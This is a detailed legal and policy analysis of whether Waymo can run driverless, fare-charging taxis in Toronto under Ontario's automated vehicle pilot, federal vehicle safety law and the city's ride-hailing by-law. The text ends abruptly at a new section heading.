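The argument against paid rides rests on the word "only". A customer who pays $20 to get from Liberty Village to a dentist on Bloor Street is buying transport, and the car makes the trip because she wants to go there. Waymo may learn from the trip, but it also learns from its paid trips in Phoenix, where the service is an ordinary business. If collecting data were enough to make a trip a test, the word "only" would exclude almost nothing.

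Ontario's wording elsewhere supports this narrow reading. Ontario's *Highway Traffic Act* (1990) allows pilots for research, testing or evaluation, but section 5 permits driving only for testing. The province's special licence plates for vehicle manufacturers cover demonstrations and exhibitions as well as tests. Ontario's *O. Reg. 161/25* (2025), which set up the truck pilot, omits the phrase "only for testing purposes". Forster reports that California also separates testing from charging fares, requiring companies to have one permit to carry passengers during driverless tests and another to charge them.

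The argument for allowing paying passengers starts with the pilot's purpose, "to evaluate the use of automated vehicles on highways". Waymo plans to use its vehicles as taxis, and it can't fully test a taxi service without customers. It needs to know whether the car can find a legal place to stop when a passenger is waiting on the wrong side of King Street, and how long people take to get in. The regulation also sets a higher insurance minimum for vehicles that seat eight or more, which implies that pilot vehicles may carry passengers. If a ride with a passenger can count as a test, charging a fare doesn't obviously change that.

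Both readings are reasonable, and the answer would probably depend on the scale of the service. Thirty cars charging fares for six months, under a plan that sets out what Waymo wants to learn, could fairly count as a test, but a service open to anyone at any hour, with no end date, would be very hard to call one.

The Registrar can't remove the doubt by approving fares, because section 5 requires a testing purpose in addition to an approval. Fare approval would make prosecution unlikely, but a court could still read the regulation differently. The fine for breaking a pilot regulation is only $250 to $2,500, so losing its approval would be a more serious consequence for Waymo.

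Free rides for employees or invited guests would fit the pilot more easily. They would also avoid a separate offence that Ontario's *Transportation Statute Law Amendment Act, 2005* created for picking up passengers for compensation without a required licence. "Compensation" includes indirect rewards, so a ride that a sponsor paid for might not count as free. The offence also covers anyone who arranges such a ride, so the lack of a driver wouldn't exempt Waymo.

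### Gatik's grocery deliveries as a precedent

Gatik's work for Loblaw suggests that Ontario already tolerates some commercial activity in the pilot, since the trucks carry goods for the grocer's business rather than test loads.

The newer truck pilot, which began in August 2025, lets companies carry commercial freight. But in June 2025, the Ontario Ministry of Transportation listed Gatik as an active participant in the older pilot. Any deliveries that Gatik's automated trucks made for Loblaw before August 2025 therefore came under the same testing-only limit that now applies to Waymo.

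The later deliveries are a weaker precedent. The rollout of 50 trucks, which expanded an existing fleet, became public in September 2025, when both pilots were running. BNN Bloomberg's report refers only to "the provincial pilot program". The Ontario Ministry of Transportation's *Automated Commercial Motor Vehicle Pilot Program* states that the older pilot covers light-duty delivery trucks and vans, while the newer one covers heavier trucks. Each truck's weight would therefore help determine which rules apply to it.

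Magna's approval to test delivery vehicles, on which the City of Toronto reported, is a second example from the older pilot.

Waymo can reasonably argue that a car carrying a paying passenger is still being driven "only for testing purposes", since the ministry has tolerated Gatik's trucks carrying Loblaw's groceries under that condition. Section 5 doesn't distinguish between people and goods. But the ministry doesn't appear to have published its legal reasoning on Gatik, and its tolerance of one company's deliveries wouldn't bind a court. Officials could also reasonably be more cautious about passengers than about groceries.

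### What the ministry has said about fares

The closest thing to a public position on fares is the Ontario Ministry of Transportation's *Proposed Amendments to Ontario Regulation 306/15* (2021), which suggested letting pilot participants with manufacturer plates carry goods and charge a fee. The ministry wrote that this would help companies "fully test their vehicles' capabilities, service delivery models" and the likely demand.

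That explanation helps Waymo because it treats charging a fee as part of a test. The proposal also implies that the existing obstacle to fees was in the rules for manufacturer plates, which are in a different regulation. Companies often need those plates for vehicles that don't meet federal safety standards, such as driverless shuttles. Waymo's converted Jaguars can probably use ordinary plates and avoid that obstacle.

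The ministry made five other main proposals, on topics such as farm vehicles and sidewalk delivery robots. One would have opened the pilot to any organisation able to meet the pilot's obligations, including transit companies and municipalities. That might have let Element apply for its own approval.

The public had 45 days to comment on the proposals, and the Ontario Ministry of Transportation received eight responses. In July 2023, the ministry said the proposals were still under active review. On 8 August 2025, almost four years after publishing them, it dropped them all. It described the responses as generally positive "with some reservations" and gave no reason related to fares. The decision therefore doesn't show that the ministry opposes paid rides, but Waymo still has no written permission to offer them.

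### Why the pilot ends on 13 October 2027

Ontario originally scheduled the pilot to run from 1 January 2016 to 1 January 2026. With five weeks left, the cabinet extended it to 13 October 2027 through the Government of Ontario's *O. Reg. 268/25* (2025), which changed nothing else.

The pilot's new end date in 2027 is the latest the law allows. Section 228 of the Highway Traffic Act requires every pilot regulation to end by the twelfth anniversary of its filing. Ontario filed this one on 13 October 2015, more than two months before the pilot opened, so the extension added less than two years.

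| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 October 2015 | Ontario files the regulation, which starts the twelve-year limit |
| 1 January 2016 | The pilot opens |
| 27 November 2025 | The cabinet extends the pilot |
| 1 January 2026 | The original end date |
| 16 October 2026 | Waymo announces its Toronto plans |
| 13 October 2027 | The pilot ends |
| 2028 | Waymo's target for its first riders |

The pilot ends just under a year after Waymo's announcement. Even if Waymo carried its first rider on January 1, 2028, that would be eleven weeks after the pilot ended.

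The gap affects testing as well as fares, because Waymo's approval exists only under this regulation and can't be used after it ends. If Waymo runs empty cars for some months before admitting the public, as it does in the United States, some of those tests will probably fall after October 2027 too. EconoTimes noted that Waymo hasn't specified which rules would govern its commercial service after the pilot.

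### The evaluation that was due before 2026

The Government of Ontario's *O. Reg. 517/18* (2018) required the minister to complete an evaluation of automated vehicles in the pilot before 1 January 2026, which matched the pilot's original ten-year term. The cabinet did not change this deadline when it extended the pilot.

The ministry doesn't appear to have published an evaluation. The regulation doesn't require publication, so the minister may have finished one in private. Even if the minister missed the deadline, the extension is probably still valid, because section 228 doesn't make an evaluation a condition of extending a pilot.

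Little of what the ministry has learned is public. Its June 2025 slides list eight lessons only as headings, such as "Public Acceptance" and "Testing Costs and Commercialization". They end with a question for the audience about whether automated vehicles should be as safe as human drivers, significantly safer or nearly perfect. Ontario will need to decide this before it writes rules for a driverless taxi service.

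In 2025, the City of Toronto recommended that the ministry make companies report on matters such as congestion, parking and behaviour at the curb. It also wanted companies to share the data with municipalities, with personal information anonymised.

An evaluation finished on time would have had limited value for Waymo's case anyway. By 2021, the ministry had approved only two of the pilot's 14 organisations for driverless testing. An evaluation in 2025 would also have come before Waymo arrived, so it couldn't have included results from Waymo's cars in Toronto.

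### If nothing replaces the regulation

The pilot regulation contains both the ban on Level 4 cars and the exception for approved tests, so both would end with it on 14 October 2027. Waymo would then be subject to the ordinary Highway Traffic Act, which regulates human drivers. It is not clear that automated vehicles would become either illegal or unregulated.

A person could very likely still drive a Jaguar manually around Toronto to map the streets, because without the pilot's ban the car would be an SUV with a licensed driver and some unusual equipment. The legal status of supervised tests would be less certain, though Waymo could reasonably argue that the specialist in the driver's seat was the driver. It might then need less permission for these tests than it does today.

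The legal position would be least certain for cars with nobody in the driver's seat. They would lose their exemption from the stunt-driving rule against driving from outside that seat. If a court decided that Waymo or its remote operator was "driving" such a car, that rule and the licensing rules for drivers could apply. Waymo might argue that nobody was driving, so no driver had broken a rule, but it would be risky to launch a taxi service on that argument.

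Ontario evidently wrote the exemption because it saw a conflict with the ordinary rules. In the truck pilot, it went further and exempted companies that comply with the regulation from any provision of the Act that is inconsistent with their testing.

The Act's duty to report accidents is a poor fit for driverless vehicles. Under section 199, the person "in charge" of a vehicle must report certain collisions to the police immediately. If that person is physically unable to, another occupant must do it. In a driverless taxi, it's unclear who is in charge, and the only occupant may be a passenger who was asleep. The pilot regulation applies the Act to automated vehicles "with necessary modifications", which gives officials and courts some room to adapt such rules. That phrase would lapse with the rest of the regulation.

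People injured by an automated vehicle would also lose some protection. The pilot's rule on recovering losses from the owner or lessee of a driverless car would end, and an injured person might have to argue about who was driving. Minimum liability insurance would fall to the amount required for an ordinary driver, although Waymo would presumably carry more. The pilot's special collision and annual reports would also stop.

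### What Ontario could do

Ontario could extend the current pilot only by changing the Act first. The Legislature would have to pass a bill that lengthened the twelve-year limit or exempted this pilot from it, and the cabinet would then need to amend the regulation. Under section 228, a pilot regulation prevails if it conflicts with the Act, but that probably wouldn't let the cabinet skip the bill, because the time limit is a condition for making a valid pilot regulation.

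The Ontario Ministry of Transportation's willingness to extend other pilots is therefore not much of a guide to what will happen when this one ends in 2027. Its *Cargo Power-Assisted Bicycles Pilot Extension* proposed a second five years for cargo e-bikes, which would bring that pilot's total to ten years, within the limit.

A new pilot would be simpler because the limit applies to each regulation. The cabinet could make a new regulation for passenger cars and start another period of up to twelve years without going to the Legislature. The wording of section 228 doesn't forbid this, though an opponent might object that it evades the limit. The truck pilot, which has a ten-year term that runs to 2035, offers a model.

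The cabinet could also use a new pilot to settle whether participants can charge fares. Copying the truck regulation would help, since it lacks the word "only", but it still refers to approval "to test". A sentence allowing participants to carry passengers for payment would be much clearer. If the cabinet instead copied the current section 5, Waymo could test in 2028, but it would still be unclear whether it could charge passengers.

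Permanent rules would best suit a commercial service, and Ontario may not need a new Act to make them. The Government of Ontario's *Safer Roads and Communities Act, 2024* (2024) includes powers to create classes of vehicles by regulation, set their standards and insurance, and exempt them from parts of the Highway Traffic Act. A class can depend on how people use the vehicles, so the cabinet could in principle create one for driverless taxis. These powers have no twelve-year limit and don't require a testing purpose.

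The powers take effect only when the government proclaims them in force. The June 2025 version of the Highway Traffic Act listed a related change to the pilot rules as not yet in force, which suggests the new powers weren't in force then either. The explanatory note to the 2024 Act doesn't mention automated vehicles, so Ontario may not have had robotaxis in mind. If a government wanted a public debate on liability or safety standards, it could still put a full bill before the Legislature.

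Ontario can make regulations quickly once ministers have decided what they want. The cabinet made, filed and brought into force the 2025 extension in one day. The truck pilot had a 29-day public comment period, so Ontario could consult on a new car pilot in the first half of 2027 and still have it ready by October. Working out the policy usually takes longer than the formal steps. Ontario spent four years on the abandoned amendments, for example.

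### What the government has said in 2026

Neither Premier Doug Ford nor his transportation minister appears to have said publicly in 2026 what will follow the pilot, and there is no sign of a consultation or bill on a replacement. A week before Waymo's announcement, Forster described the program's future as uncertain.

McGrath wrote that the Ford government supports automated vehicles for the sake of jobs in Ontario's auto industry. But he thought the premier was also very sensitive to complaints from motorists, who might hate sharing the road with cautious robotaxis. If he is right, how Waymo's test cars behave in Toronto traffic over the next few months could influence what Ontario does next.

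The ministry's older statements suggest that it sees the pilot as preparation for wider use. In 2021, it wrote that the pilot would let it evaluate the safety of automated vehicles before they became "widely available to the public". It also said it wanted Ontario to lead in their "deployment and adoption". This is encouraging for Waymo, but it doesn't commit the province to having a commercial framework ready by 2028.

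## Which federal rules apply to the vehicles?

Federal law regulates the vehicle but does not license the driving system. A company certifies that its cars meet national safety standards, and Transport Canada checks afterwards. These rules don't expire when Ontario's pilot ends, and they allow a car that meets the standards to carry paying passengers. They are unlikely to delay Waymo's Jaguars, which still have steering wheels and pedals. They are more likely to delay the Ojai, Waymo's newer van, because the Chinese carmaker Zeekr builds it.

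### How companies certify their own cars

Canada's *Motor Vehicle Safety Act* (1993) covers vehicles that companies import, or make in Canada and ship between provinces. The Canada Motor Vehicle Safety Standards contain the detailed requirements for brakes, lights, crash protection and other features. Most standards set a result that the vehicle must achieve and leave the design to the manufacturer.

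Manufacturers test their own vehicles and keep the records to show the government, according to *Canada's Safety Framework for Connected and Automated Vehicles 2.0*, which Transport Canada released in February 2025. Officials don't approve each model before it goes on sale. The United States has a similar system, known as self-certification. Transport Canada's inspectors test vehicles, review companies' documents and investigate possible defects. Since October 2023, the department has also been able to fine companies.

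None of the standards yet covers how well a driving system drives. In a 2026 public consultation on a United Nations rule for these systems, Transport Canada wrote that the rule could help it develop such a standard. For now, a company can permanently import a car with a driving system if the car meets the existing requirements.

Waymo's main legal obstacles to driverless service are provincial. *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Osler, states that "comprehensive regulations must be in place" before driverless vehicles can occupy Canadian roads. That may be good policy, but it overstates what federal law currently requires.

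### Recalls and driving software

The Act also requires a company to notify the minister of transport when it learns of a defect in a vehicle's "design, manufacture or functioning" that is likely to affect safety. Transport Canada includes defects caused by automated technology, so the duty covers driving software even without a standard for it. If a software update made Waymo's cars misjudge their stopping distance on ice, that could be a defect even though every brake part worked.

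The minister gained the power to order recalls in March 2018, according to the Government of Canada's *Passage of new legislation allows Minister to order vehicle recalls* (2018). Before ordering a company to correct a defect, the minister must:

1. reach a preliminary view, based on tests or other research and in consultation with the company;
2. give the company the reasons and invite a written response;
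3. publish a notice that lets anyone comment;
4. consider the relevant information before making a final decision.

This procedure is fair but slow. The Act's recall sections also don't expressly let the minister take cars off the road while a company works on a repair. In an emergency, Ontario could act sooner by revoking Waymo's approval.

Much of the recall law protects people who own the car they drive, for example by letting the minister make the company pay for repairs. These protections matter less for a taxi fleet whose operator would fix its own cars, often with a software update, as Waymo has done in US recalls. The reporting duty is more useful here because the minister must immediately pass the details of a defect notice to every province, so Ontario would learn of a fault even if Waymo hadn't told the province.

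It is less certain who must report a fault in a converted car. The duties fall on companies that apply the national safety mark (the symbol of compliance) to a vehicle, sell a vehicle that carries it, or import one. Jaguar built the I-Pace, but the faulty software would be Waymo's. If Waymo imported the cars, it would be the obvious company to hold responsible, though it might argue that it imported them to operate, not sell.

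### How Ontario's pilot brings in the federal rules

Ontario makes federal compliance a condition of testing. The Government of Ontario's pilot regulation, *Pilot Project* (2015), does not allow the driving system in a converted vehicle to make that vehicle non-compliant "in any respect" with the federal Act or its safety regulations. A roof sensor that blocked a required light could break this rule even if the car drove well.

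If a manufacturer built a vehicle as an automated vehicle, the driving system must meet any federal requirements for such systems that applied in the year of manufacture. This requirement has little effect today, but a new federal standard would apply in the pilot without any change to Ontario's regulation. The manufacturer must also have permission to use the national safety mark or be on the federal register of foreign manufacturers.

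The Ontario Ministry of Transportation tells applicants that a vehicle that doesn't meet all the federal requirements needs an exemption from Transport Canada before testing. A federal compliance problem with Waymo's cars would therefore also affect its application to the province.

### Routes for a vehicle that does not comply

Federal law offers three routes, and only one of them would suit a permanent taxi service.

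| Route | What it is for | Main conditions | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary import | Exhibition, demonstration, evaluation or testing | Transport Canada accepts a declaration before the vehicle reaches the border | Up to a year, or longer if authorised |
| Exemption under section 9 of the Motor Vehicle Safety Act | New safety features, or new kinds of vehicles and technology | No substantial loss of overall safety | A period set by the minister, who can grant a new exemption when it ends |
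| Exemption under section 6.7 of the Canada Transportation Act | Research, development or testing that promotes innovation | The exemption is in the public interest | Up to five years |

Temporary import suits mapping and early tests. Officials may ask for evidence of a real test program, such as a test plan, according to Transport Canada's 2021 *Guidelines for testing automated driving systems in Canada*. When the permission runs out, the company must export or destroy the vehicle, though it may be able to donate it instead to a museum or school that keeps it off public roads.

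It is hard to build a business on vehicles that have to leave the country. It is also unclear, as with Ontario's pilot, whether a paid ride can count as a test under the permitted purposes. Transport Canada appears fairly relaxed about some commercial activity. In slides from 2025, Burns, an official there, noted that Canadian trials were moving from early development towards "actual commercial activities as part of projects". But Burns was describing what companies were doing, not giving a legal ruling on fares.

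A section 9 exemption would suit a permanent service better because it doesn't require a testing purpose. A company applies for a whole model, and the minister can exempt it from particular standards. A taxi without a steering wheel could plausibly qualify as a new kind of vehicle, but the company would have to show that the model was still about as safe overall. The minister must publish each exemption order. The Canada Gazette's *Regulations Amending the Motor Vehicle Safety Regulations (Vehicle Exemptions)* (2023) also require a label on every vehicle of the model.

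The Canada Transportation Act route is broader in one way, because the minister can waive any requirement of the Motor Vehicle Safety Act, not just its standards. But it has the same weakness as temporary import, because it is also tied to research, development or testing. Under either exemption, the manufacturer would still have to correct safety defects.

It is unclear how temporary import fits with Ontario's rules. It is not strictly an exemption, and Ontario's conversion rule makes no exception for it, so a strict official could reject a temporarily imported Jaguar if the driving system made it non-compliant. The more practical reading is that a car complies with the Act if it enters Canada by a route the Act provides. The Ontario Ministry of Transportation asks only for an "appropriate" exemption in its application guide, which leaves room for that reading.

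Waymo would also have to follow customs rules. Test vehicles may qualify for relief from duty and sales tax for up to 18 months. A car that entered under this relief in October 2026 would reach the limit in April 2028.

### What Transport Canada recommends

Transport Canada's testing guidelines apply to temporary trials of Level 3, 4 and 5 vehicles, not to a permanent service. By law, a company must get provincial approval, follow the import rules and obtain any licences it needs for wireless equipment. Transport Canada also recommends that companies contact it first to discuss their plans. A safety management plan, which sets out the procedures staff follow during a trial, is compulsory only if the province requires one.

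The department's Safety Assessment for automated driving systems, which it published in 2019, is voluntary too. It asks companies to review their vehicles against 13 outcomes. Several go further than Ontario's form:

- the company has tested the system in various weather conditions and against unexpected events;
- backup systems detect faults and bring the car to a safe state;
- the company checks that the whole vehicle still works safely after a software update or modification;
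- after a collision, the company shares the vehicle's data with investigators.

The guidelines also recommend that companies test for the conditions they can reasonably expect where and when the trial takes place. For a year-round trial in Toronto, that means snow and ice. Ontario's form doesn't require winter tests.

The assessment has no pass mark and doesn't define words such as "adequate" and "sufficient". Officials may follow up with questions, but they don't issue an approval. A company could fill the document with generalities. Transport Canada strongly encourages companies to publish a version, which may be the most useful part for Toronto because residents would learn far more about Waymo's cars from a detailed public assessment than from Ontario's form.

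### The Jaguar I-Pace

Waymo's Jaguars should be able to meet the federal vehicle rules fairly easily. Jaguar sold the I-Pace in Canada, so it had to certify those cars to Canadian standards. Waymo's conversion keeps the driver's controls, which avoids the most obvious conflict with rules written for human drivers.

Certification applies to the particular vehicle, though, and Waymo's cars presumably began as American-market models. The two countries' standards differ slightly. For example, only Canada requires daytime running lights. Waymo would need to show that its cars met the Canadian standards both before and after it added the sensors, or use one of the three routes.

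Ontario's approval of Waymo is consistent with the Jaguars either meeting federal safety standards or being imported temporarily. In 2028, compliant cars could stay and carry passengers, but temporarily imported ones would need a new federal legal basis to do so.

### The Zeekr van and Chinese technology

Zeekr builds the Ojai's base vehicle in China, and Waymo adds its driving system in Arizona. For permanent use in Canada, the van would need certification to Canadian standards or an exemption. Waymo can use it in the United States, which is a good sign because the two countries' rules are closely aligned, but that doesn't satisfy the Canadian requirement. A version without a steering wheel or pedals would probably need an exemption from any standard that assumes a car has them.

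Ontario would also have to decide whether the Ojai van is a converted vehicle. If it treated the van as automated from the start, Waymo would have to show that it qualifies as the manufacturer, which is harder than showing that it converted a Jaguar.

Chinese technology raises a separate problem. The United States has banned Chinese-linked connectivity software in vehicles from model year 2027 and the related hardware from model year 2030. In 2024, Chrystia Freeland, then deputy prime minister, told reporters that Canada was "absolutely" taking steps to match the American plan, according to The Logic. But Global China EV, a trade site, reported in February 2026 that Canada had introduced no equivalent.

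Trinh (2026) reports in *Concerns Canada's EV policy opens door to Chinese 'Trojan horse'* that Canada has since cut its tariff on Chinese electric cars from 100 per cent to 6.1 per cent for up to 49,000 cars this fiscal year. If customs officials regarded the Ojai as Chinese despite the work done in Arizona, it would presumably need a place in that quota to get the lower rate. The tariff on a $60,000 van would be $3,660 at the lower rate and $60,000 at the higher one.

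New security restrictions are still possible. In November 2026 the transport minister promised a review of where Chinese electric vehicles may drive, according to Global News' *Canada to review where Chinese EVs are allowed to drive*. Waymo could easily follow a ban near military bases, for example, because it already controls where its cars go. A ban on Chinese connectivity technology would be more serious, because the Ojai's future in Canada would depend on who supplied its software and communications hardware and on how the rule treated vehicles from Chinese companies.

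Federal security officials' concerns go beyond where a vehicle is made. Narcity's *Connected vehicle data 'can have intelligence value' to adversaries* describes a government memo warning that data from advanced electric vehicles could help someone track people or carry out surveillance. The radio station CJME reported that the memo also listed foreign ownership of the cloud systems behind connected devices as a possible risk. Read literally, that could apply to an American company's Jaguars as well as a Chinese-built van.

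A commentary in the magazine Policy Options argued that it was wrong to focus on the vehicles' origin, because Canada hadn't updated its privacy and consumer laws for connected cars. This is a good point about robotaxis, which film the streets all day regardless of who builds them. Canada's existing federal privacy law, the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act, would cover the personal information Waymo collects while running a commercial service in Ontario.

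### A future federal standard

The strongest candidate for a Canadian standard on driving systems is a UN rule. Transport Canada consulted on it until 1 May 2026. A UN forum adopted the rule on 24 June, according to *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026), an analysis for the law firm Bennett Jones. Canada was one of the rule's sponsors.

The rule would fill the main gap in federal law by setting requirements for the driving itself. A system would have to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". Its manufacturer would need a safety case and an audited process for managing safety, and would have to report serious incidents and submit annual safety data. The rule would also require a way to shut down a vehicle's driving system remotely and keep it off until someone authorises its return.

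None of this binds Waymo in Canada yet. Transport Canada told the public that adoption would mean Canada "must develop national regulations" containing all or part of the rule. Sandhu and colleagues, who are lawyers, write that each country decides whether and how to implement it. Their account is closer to the underlying treaty, which requires a country that votes for a rule to put it through its own rule-making process but doesn't require a particular result.

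Transport Canada would normally publish a draft for comment before making a final regulation, and it has acknowledged that laws may need to change as well. Sandhu and colleagues expect Canada to update its standards "in the coming years", so a Canadian version could well not take effect until 2028 or later. Forster reported that Waymo is registered to lobby federal officials, which gives it an opportunity to influence the result.

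Even if a new federal rule were adopted quickly, it might not apply to the first Toronto fleet. Companies certify a vehicle against the standards in force when its main assembly was completed, so a new standard would ordinarily apply to vans built later but not to Jaguars already on the road. Ottawa would have to write the rule differently to cover those Jaguars, perhaps by tying it to software updates.

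## What can the City of Toronto require?

The City of Toronto can't stop Waymo from testing, but it can require a business licence before the company charges for rides. The city's licensing by-law is written as if every car has a driver, so council would probably have to amend it before Waymo could offer paid driverless trips. This gives the city some leverage, though Ontario could take it away.

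### What the city learned from Magna's test

Waymo must send a notice and a work-zone plan before driverless tests, but these don't give the city a veto. In its 2025 report on Magna, the City of Toronto acknowledged that municipalities can't opt out of the pilot or of any particular test. The ministry also doesn't share companies' annual reports with municipalities.

The ministry went beyond what the regulation requires by letting city staff see all of Magna's application material. It also asked for their comments, without promising to act on them. Staff offered advice on operations but no opinion on how well the vehicle could drive itself. Ontario may consult the city in the same way when Waymo applies to remove its drivers, but the city can't require it to.

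Magna's three-wheeled delivery vehicles were about the size of a large cargo bike and had no room for a person. They travelled at up to 32 km/h, made no left turns and stayed on streets with limits of 40 km/h or less. A supervisor in a car followed each one, and a remote operator in Toronto could take control. According to the City of Toronto's *Automated Vehicle Pilot in Toronto* (2025), the vehicles began work on 26 May 2025.

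Councillors objected to Magna's test, partly over privacy. Magna blurred licence plates in its recordings but not faces, because a pedestrian's gaze helps the system predict whether the person will step into the road. Councillor Dianne Saxe worried that the company would send images of passersby to the United States. She conceded that the city had no legal power to stop the test but said "we can protest, we can object, we can demand better information", according to The Trillium, a news site covering Ontario politics.

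On 26 June 2025, council directed staff to tell the premier and the transportation minister that it objected, and to ask the federal and provincial privacy commissioners for advice. It got two replies:

- The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2025) hadn't investigated and couldn't give the city legal advice. It explained that federal law lets companies send personal information abroad, but that they remain responsible for information they transfer for processing. It had also contacted Magna to ask about privacy risks.
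- The provincial reply, the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *Magna Automated Vehicle Pilot* (2025), put some responsibility on the transportation ministry, which should consider privacy conditions when it approves a test.

The City of Toronto's *Correspondence Update on the Automated Vehicle Pilot Program* (2025) reports that neither the premier's office nor the ministry replied. The city clerk found nothing in the commissioners' replies for the city to act on, and noted that the city couldn't override provincial law on how private companies collect data. By then Magna had ended its Toronto pilot. The clerk didn't say why, and nothing suggests that council's objection was the cause.

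Judging by its reply, the provincial commissioner's office thinks the Registrar's conditions could cover privacy, so the city could ask for privacy conditions before Waymo gets its driverless approval.

City staff had also watched the vehicles on the road. In a letter to the ministry, Curtis (2024), in *Comments from the City of Toronto (COT) on the Proposed Extension*, listed faults seen in Magna's vehicles, an earlier city shuttle, or both. Some couldn't turn right on a red light or take turns properly at stop signs. Others braked abruptly for ordinary things or drifted out of their lane, and one shut down and rebooted in live traffic. (The letter's 2024 date is apparently a slip, since it discusses the 2025 pilot and the clerk dates it to October 2025.)

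We can infer very little from these faults about how a Waymo will drive, but they explain what the city asked for. In the letter, Curtis asked Ontario to limit each company to a small fleet until its vehicles had shown that they could obey the basic rules of the road. Curtis also asked for direct human oversight until a vehicle could deal with crossing guards and traffic agents, and for a public list of approved tests and their conditions. When the cabinet extended the pilot five weeks later, it included none of these ideas.

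### The licence Waymo would need to charge fares

Toronto licenses taxis, limousines and ride-hailing companies under Chapter 546 of its Municipal Code. Council enacted the chapter through the City of Toronto's *By-law No. 575-2016* (2016), largely to bring companies such as Uber under city rules, and has amended it several times since. The chapter's term for a ride-hailing company is "private transportation company".

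Waymo would fit that category quite well. The definition covers anyone who offers transportation to passengers in a private vehicle-for-hire, and it doesn't mention a driver. A licensed company must take all bookings through an app, as Waymo already does. The taxi category fits less well because it covers cars that pick people up at stands, on the street or through a taxi broker.

The definition also covers several businesses that together do the work of one ride-hailing company, and the city can hold them jointly responsible. If Element's customer service and fleet work made it part of such a group, Element could share responsibility for by-law breaches even if only Waymo held the licence.

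To apply for a licence, Waymo would need an Ontario business address, proof of insurance and an agreement to cover claims against the city that arise from its business. It would also have to show that it can protect personal data and produce the records the city requires. The city tests a company's data systems before it issues the licence, which the company must renew every year. New companies spend their first six months on probation, when the city can audit them at random.

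| Charge | Current amount |
|---|---|
| Company application | $22,581.68 |
| Each trip | $0.33, plus $0.10 for the accessibility fund |
| Each driver, every year | $158.76, plus $75.02 for the accessibility fund |

Waymo could easily afford to meet these requirements. Each of its U.S. cars averages about 125 paid trips a week. At that rate, Waymo would owe the city about $280,000 a year in trip charges for 100 cars in Toronto, or 43 cents a ride.

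Some smaller rules would also affect passengers. The 2016 text bans mandatory arbitration clauses, so Waymo couldn't use its terms of service to keep a Toronto passenger's claim out of court. It also sets a minimum fare of $3.25, which might make it hard for Waymo, once licensed, to give away rides as a promotion. Free rides for invited guests would probably need no city licence, because the chapter regulates transportation for a fare.

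The licence mainly covers trips that start in Toronto. For a paid ride from Pearson airport to Union Station, Waymo would have to consult Mississauga's rules and the airport authority's.

### Where the by-law assumes a driver

Waymo could meet the city's rules fairly easily if it first carried paying passengers with a specialist in the driver's seat. Each specialist would need a city licence, which Waymo would apply for on their behalf. Applicants need three years' driving experience and a certificate from an approved course covering city driving, passenger safety and anti-racism. The city also checks for criminal convictions and bad driving records, and nine demerit points are enough for a refusal.

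Toronto's by-law requires a ride-hailing driver to hold an Ontario driver's licence and undergo a criminal record check. These requirements become a problem once the car runs without a specialist inside, because driving software has no licence and can't undergo the check.

Waymo could argue that these rules don't apply. The by-law forbids a company to let "any individual" provide rides without a driver's licence from the city, and defines an individual person as a natural person. On that reading, a company whose cars have no human driver would not break the rule. This is a decent argument, although the city might answer that a remote operator is the driver. The operator would then need a full Ontario licence and a Toronto training certificate, which would be difficult for someone working in Arizona.

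The argument is weaker against the rules on what a company must tell its passengers. Before every trip, the company must give them the driver's first name and, if they ask, a photo, and that driver must be the one who provides the ride. The receipt must include the driver's first name and city licence number. Waymo can't supply these details for a car with no driver, and the 2016 text makes no exception.

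That could lead the city to refuse Waymo a licence. An applicant is normally entitled to one, but the city may refuse if there are reasonable grounds to believe that the business will break the chapter "or any law". The same ground would apply if paid rides broke Ontario's testing-only rule, so uncertainty about the provincial rules could delay the city licence too.

| City requirement | Does it fit an empty driver's seat? | What council might do |
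|---|---|---|
| Booking by app | Yes | Nothing |
| Safety inspection, winter tires, company sign | Yes | Nothing |
| Licensed, trained and screened driver | No | Exempt driverless cars, or set duties for remote staff |
| Driver's name for the passenger and on the receipt | No | Replace it with a vehicle number and a way to reach a person |
| Insurance from the moment the driver accepts a trip | Only in substance | Start the cover when the company accepts the trip |
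| Wheelchair service from companies with over 500 drivers | It would never apply | Count vehicles as well as drivers |

The vehicle rules are easier. Cars need snow or all-weather tires from December to April and a notice telling passengers to watch for bikes. Waymo must also warn passengers if a camera can record them inside the car. The city limits the age of ride-hailing vehicles, but council exempted zero-emission ones in 2023, so Waymo's electric Jaguars could stay in service past that limit. The city also bans roof lights that make a car look like a taxi. If there is any question whether the ban covers Waymo's roof-mounted sensors, the city could settle it when it inspects a car.

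The most important gap for the public is in the wheelchair rule. Under the 2016 text, a company with more than 500 licensed drivers must offer wheelchair-accessible rides at no extra cost, with waits no longer than the average for an ordinary taxi. A company with 2,000 driverless cars and no licensed drivers would never reach that threshold. It would still pay ten cents a trip into the accessibility fund, but that wouldn't make its own cars accessible to wheelchair users.

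The official in charge of licensing can publish bulletins interpreting the chapter without council's approval. A bulletin might settle whether a remote operator is a driver, but using one to cancel a duty to name the driver of each car would be legally risky. Amending the chapter would avoid that risk and let council debate what should replace driver training and screening.

### Why Ontario has the last word

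Council's authority comes from a provincial statute, the City of Toronto Act, 2006. The City of Toronto's *By-law 1517-2019* (2019), which amended Chapter 546, relied on the Act's powers over business licensing, consumer protection, and health and safety. These powers are broad, but under the Act a by-law has no effect wherever it conflicts with a provincial or federal law. A by-law that frustrates the purpose of such a law conflicts with it, even if a company could obey both.

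A by-law banning driverless cars from Queen Street would very likely fail this test while the pilot is running, because Ontario set up the pilot partly to allow trials of such cars. A by-law requiring a licence to sell rides would be much less likely to fail. Ontario makes it an offence to pick up paying passengers without a licence, which suggests that it expects cities to issue licences.

A limit on the number of driverless taxis would fall in between. The city could present it as an ordinary business rule, but if Ontario's new rules were meant to encourage commercial service, a limit of ten cars might well frustrate that purpose. The city's power over Waymo in 2028 therefore depends partly on provincial rules that don't exist yet. Toronto would do better to ask Ontario to write a municipal role into those rules than to rely on winning this argument in court.

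Even if a by-law conflicts with no existing law, the province can change the law to override it. Ontario has already done this with things Toronto had been entitled to do. In 2024 it passed Bill 212, which let it remove bike lanes that the city had installed. In a City of Toronto resolution, council opposed any duty to help and said the city shouldn't bear the costs. McGrath writes that the province later persuaded the Court of Appeal that removing the lanes was within the Legislature's power. In November 2025 Ontario also banned the speed cameras that Toronto and other municipalities had been using.

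### Caps, charges and curbs

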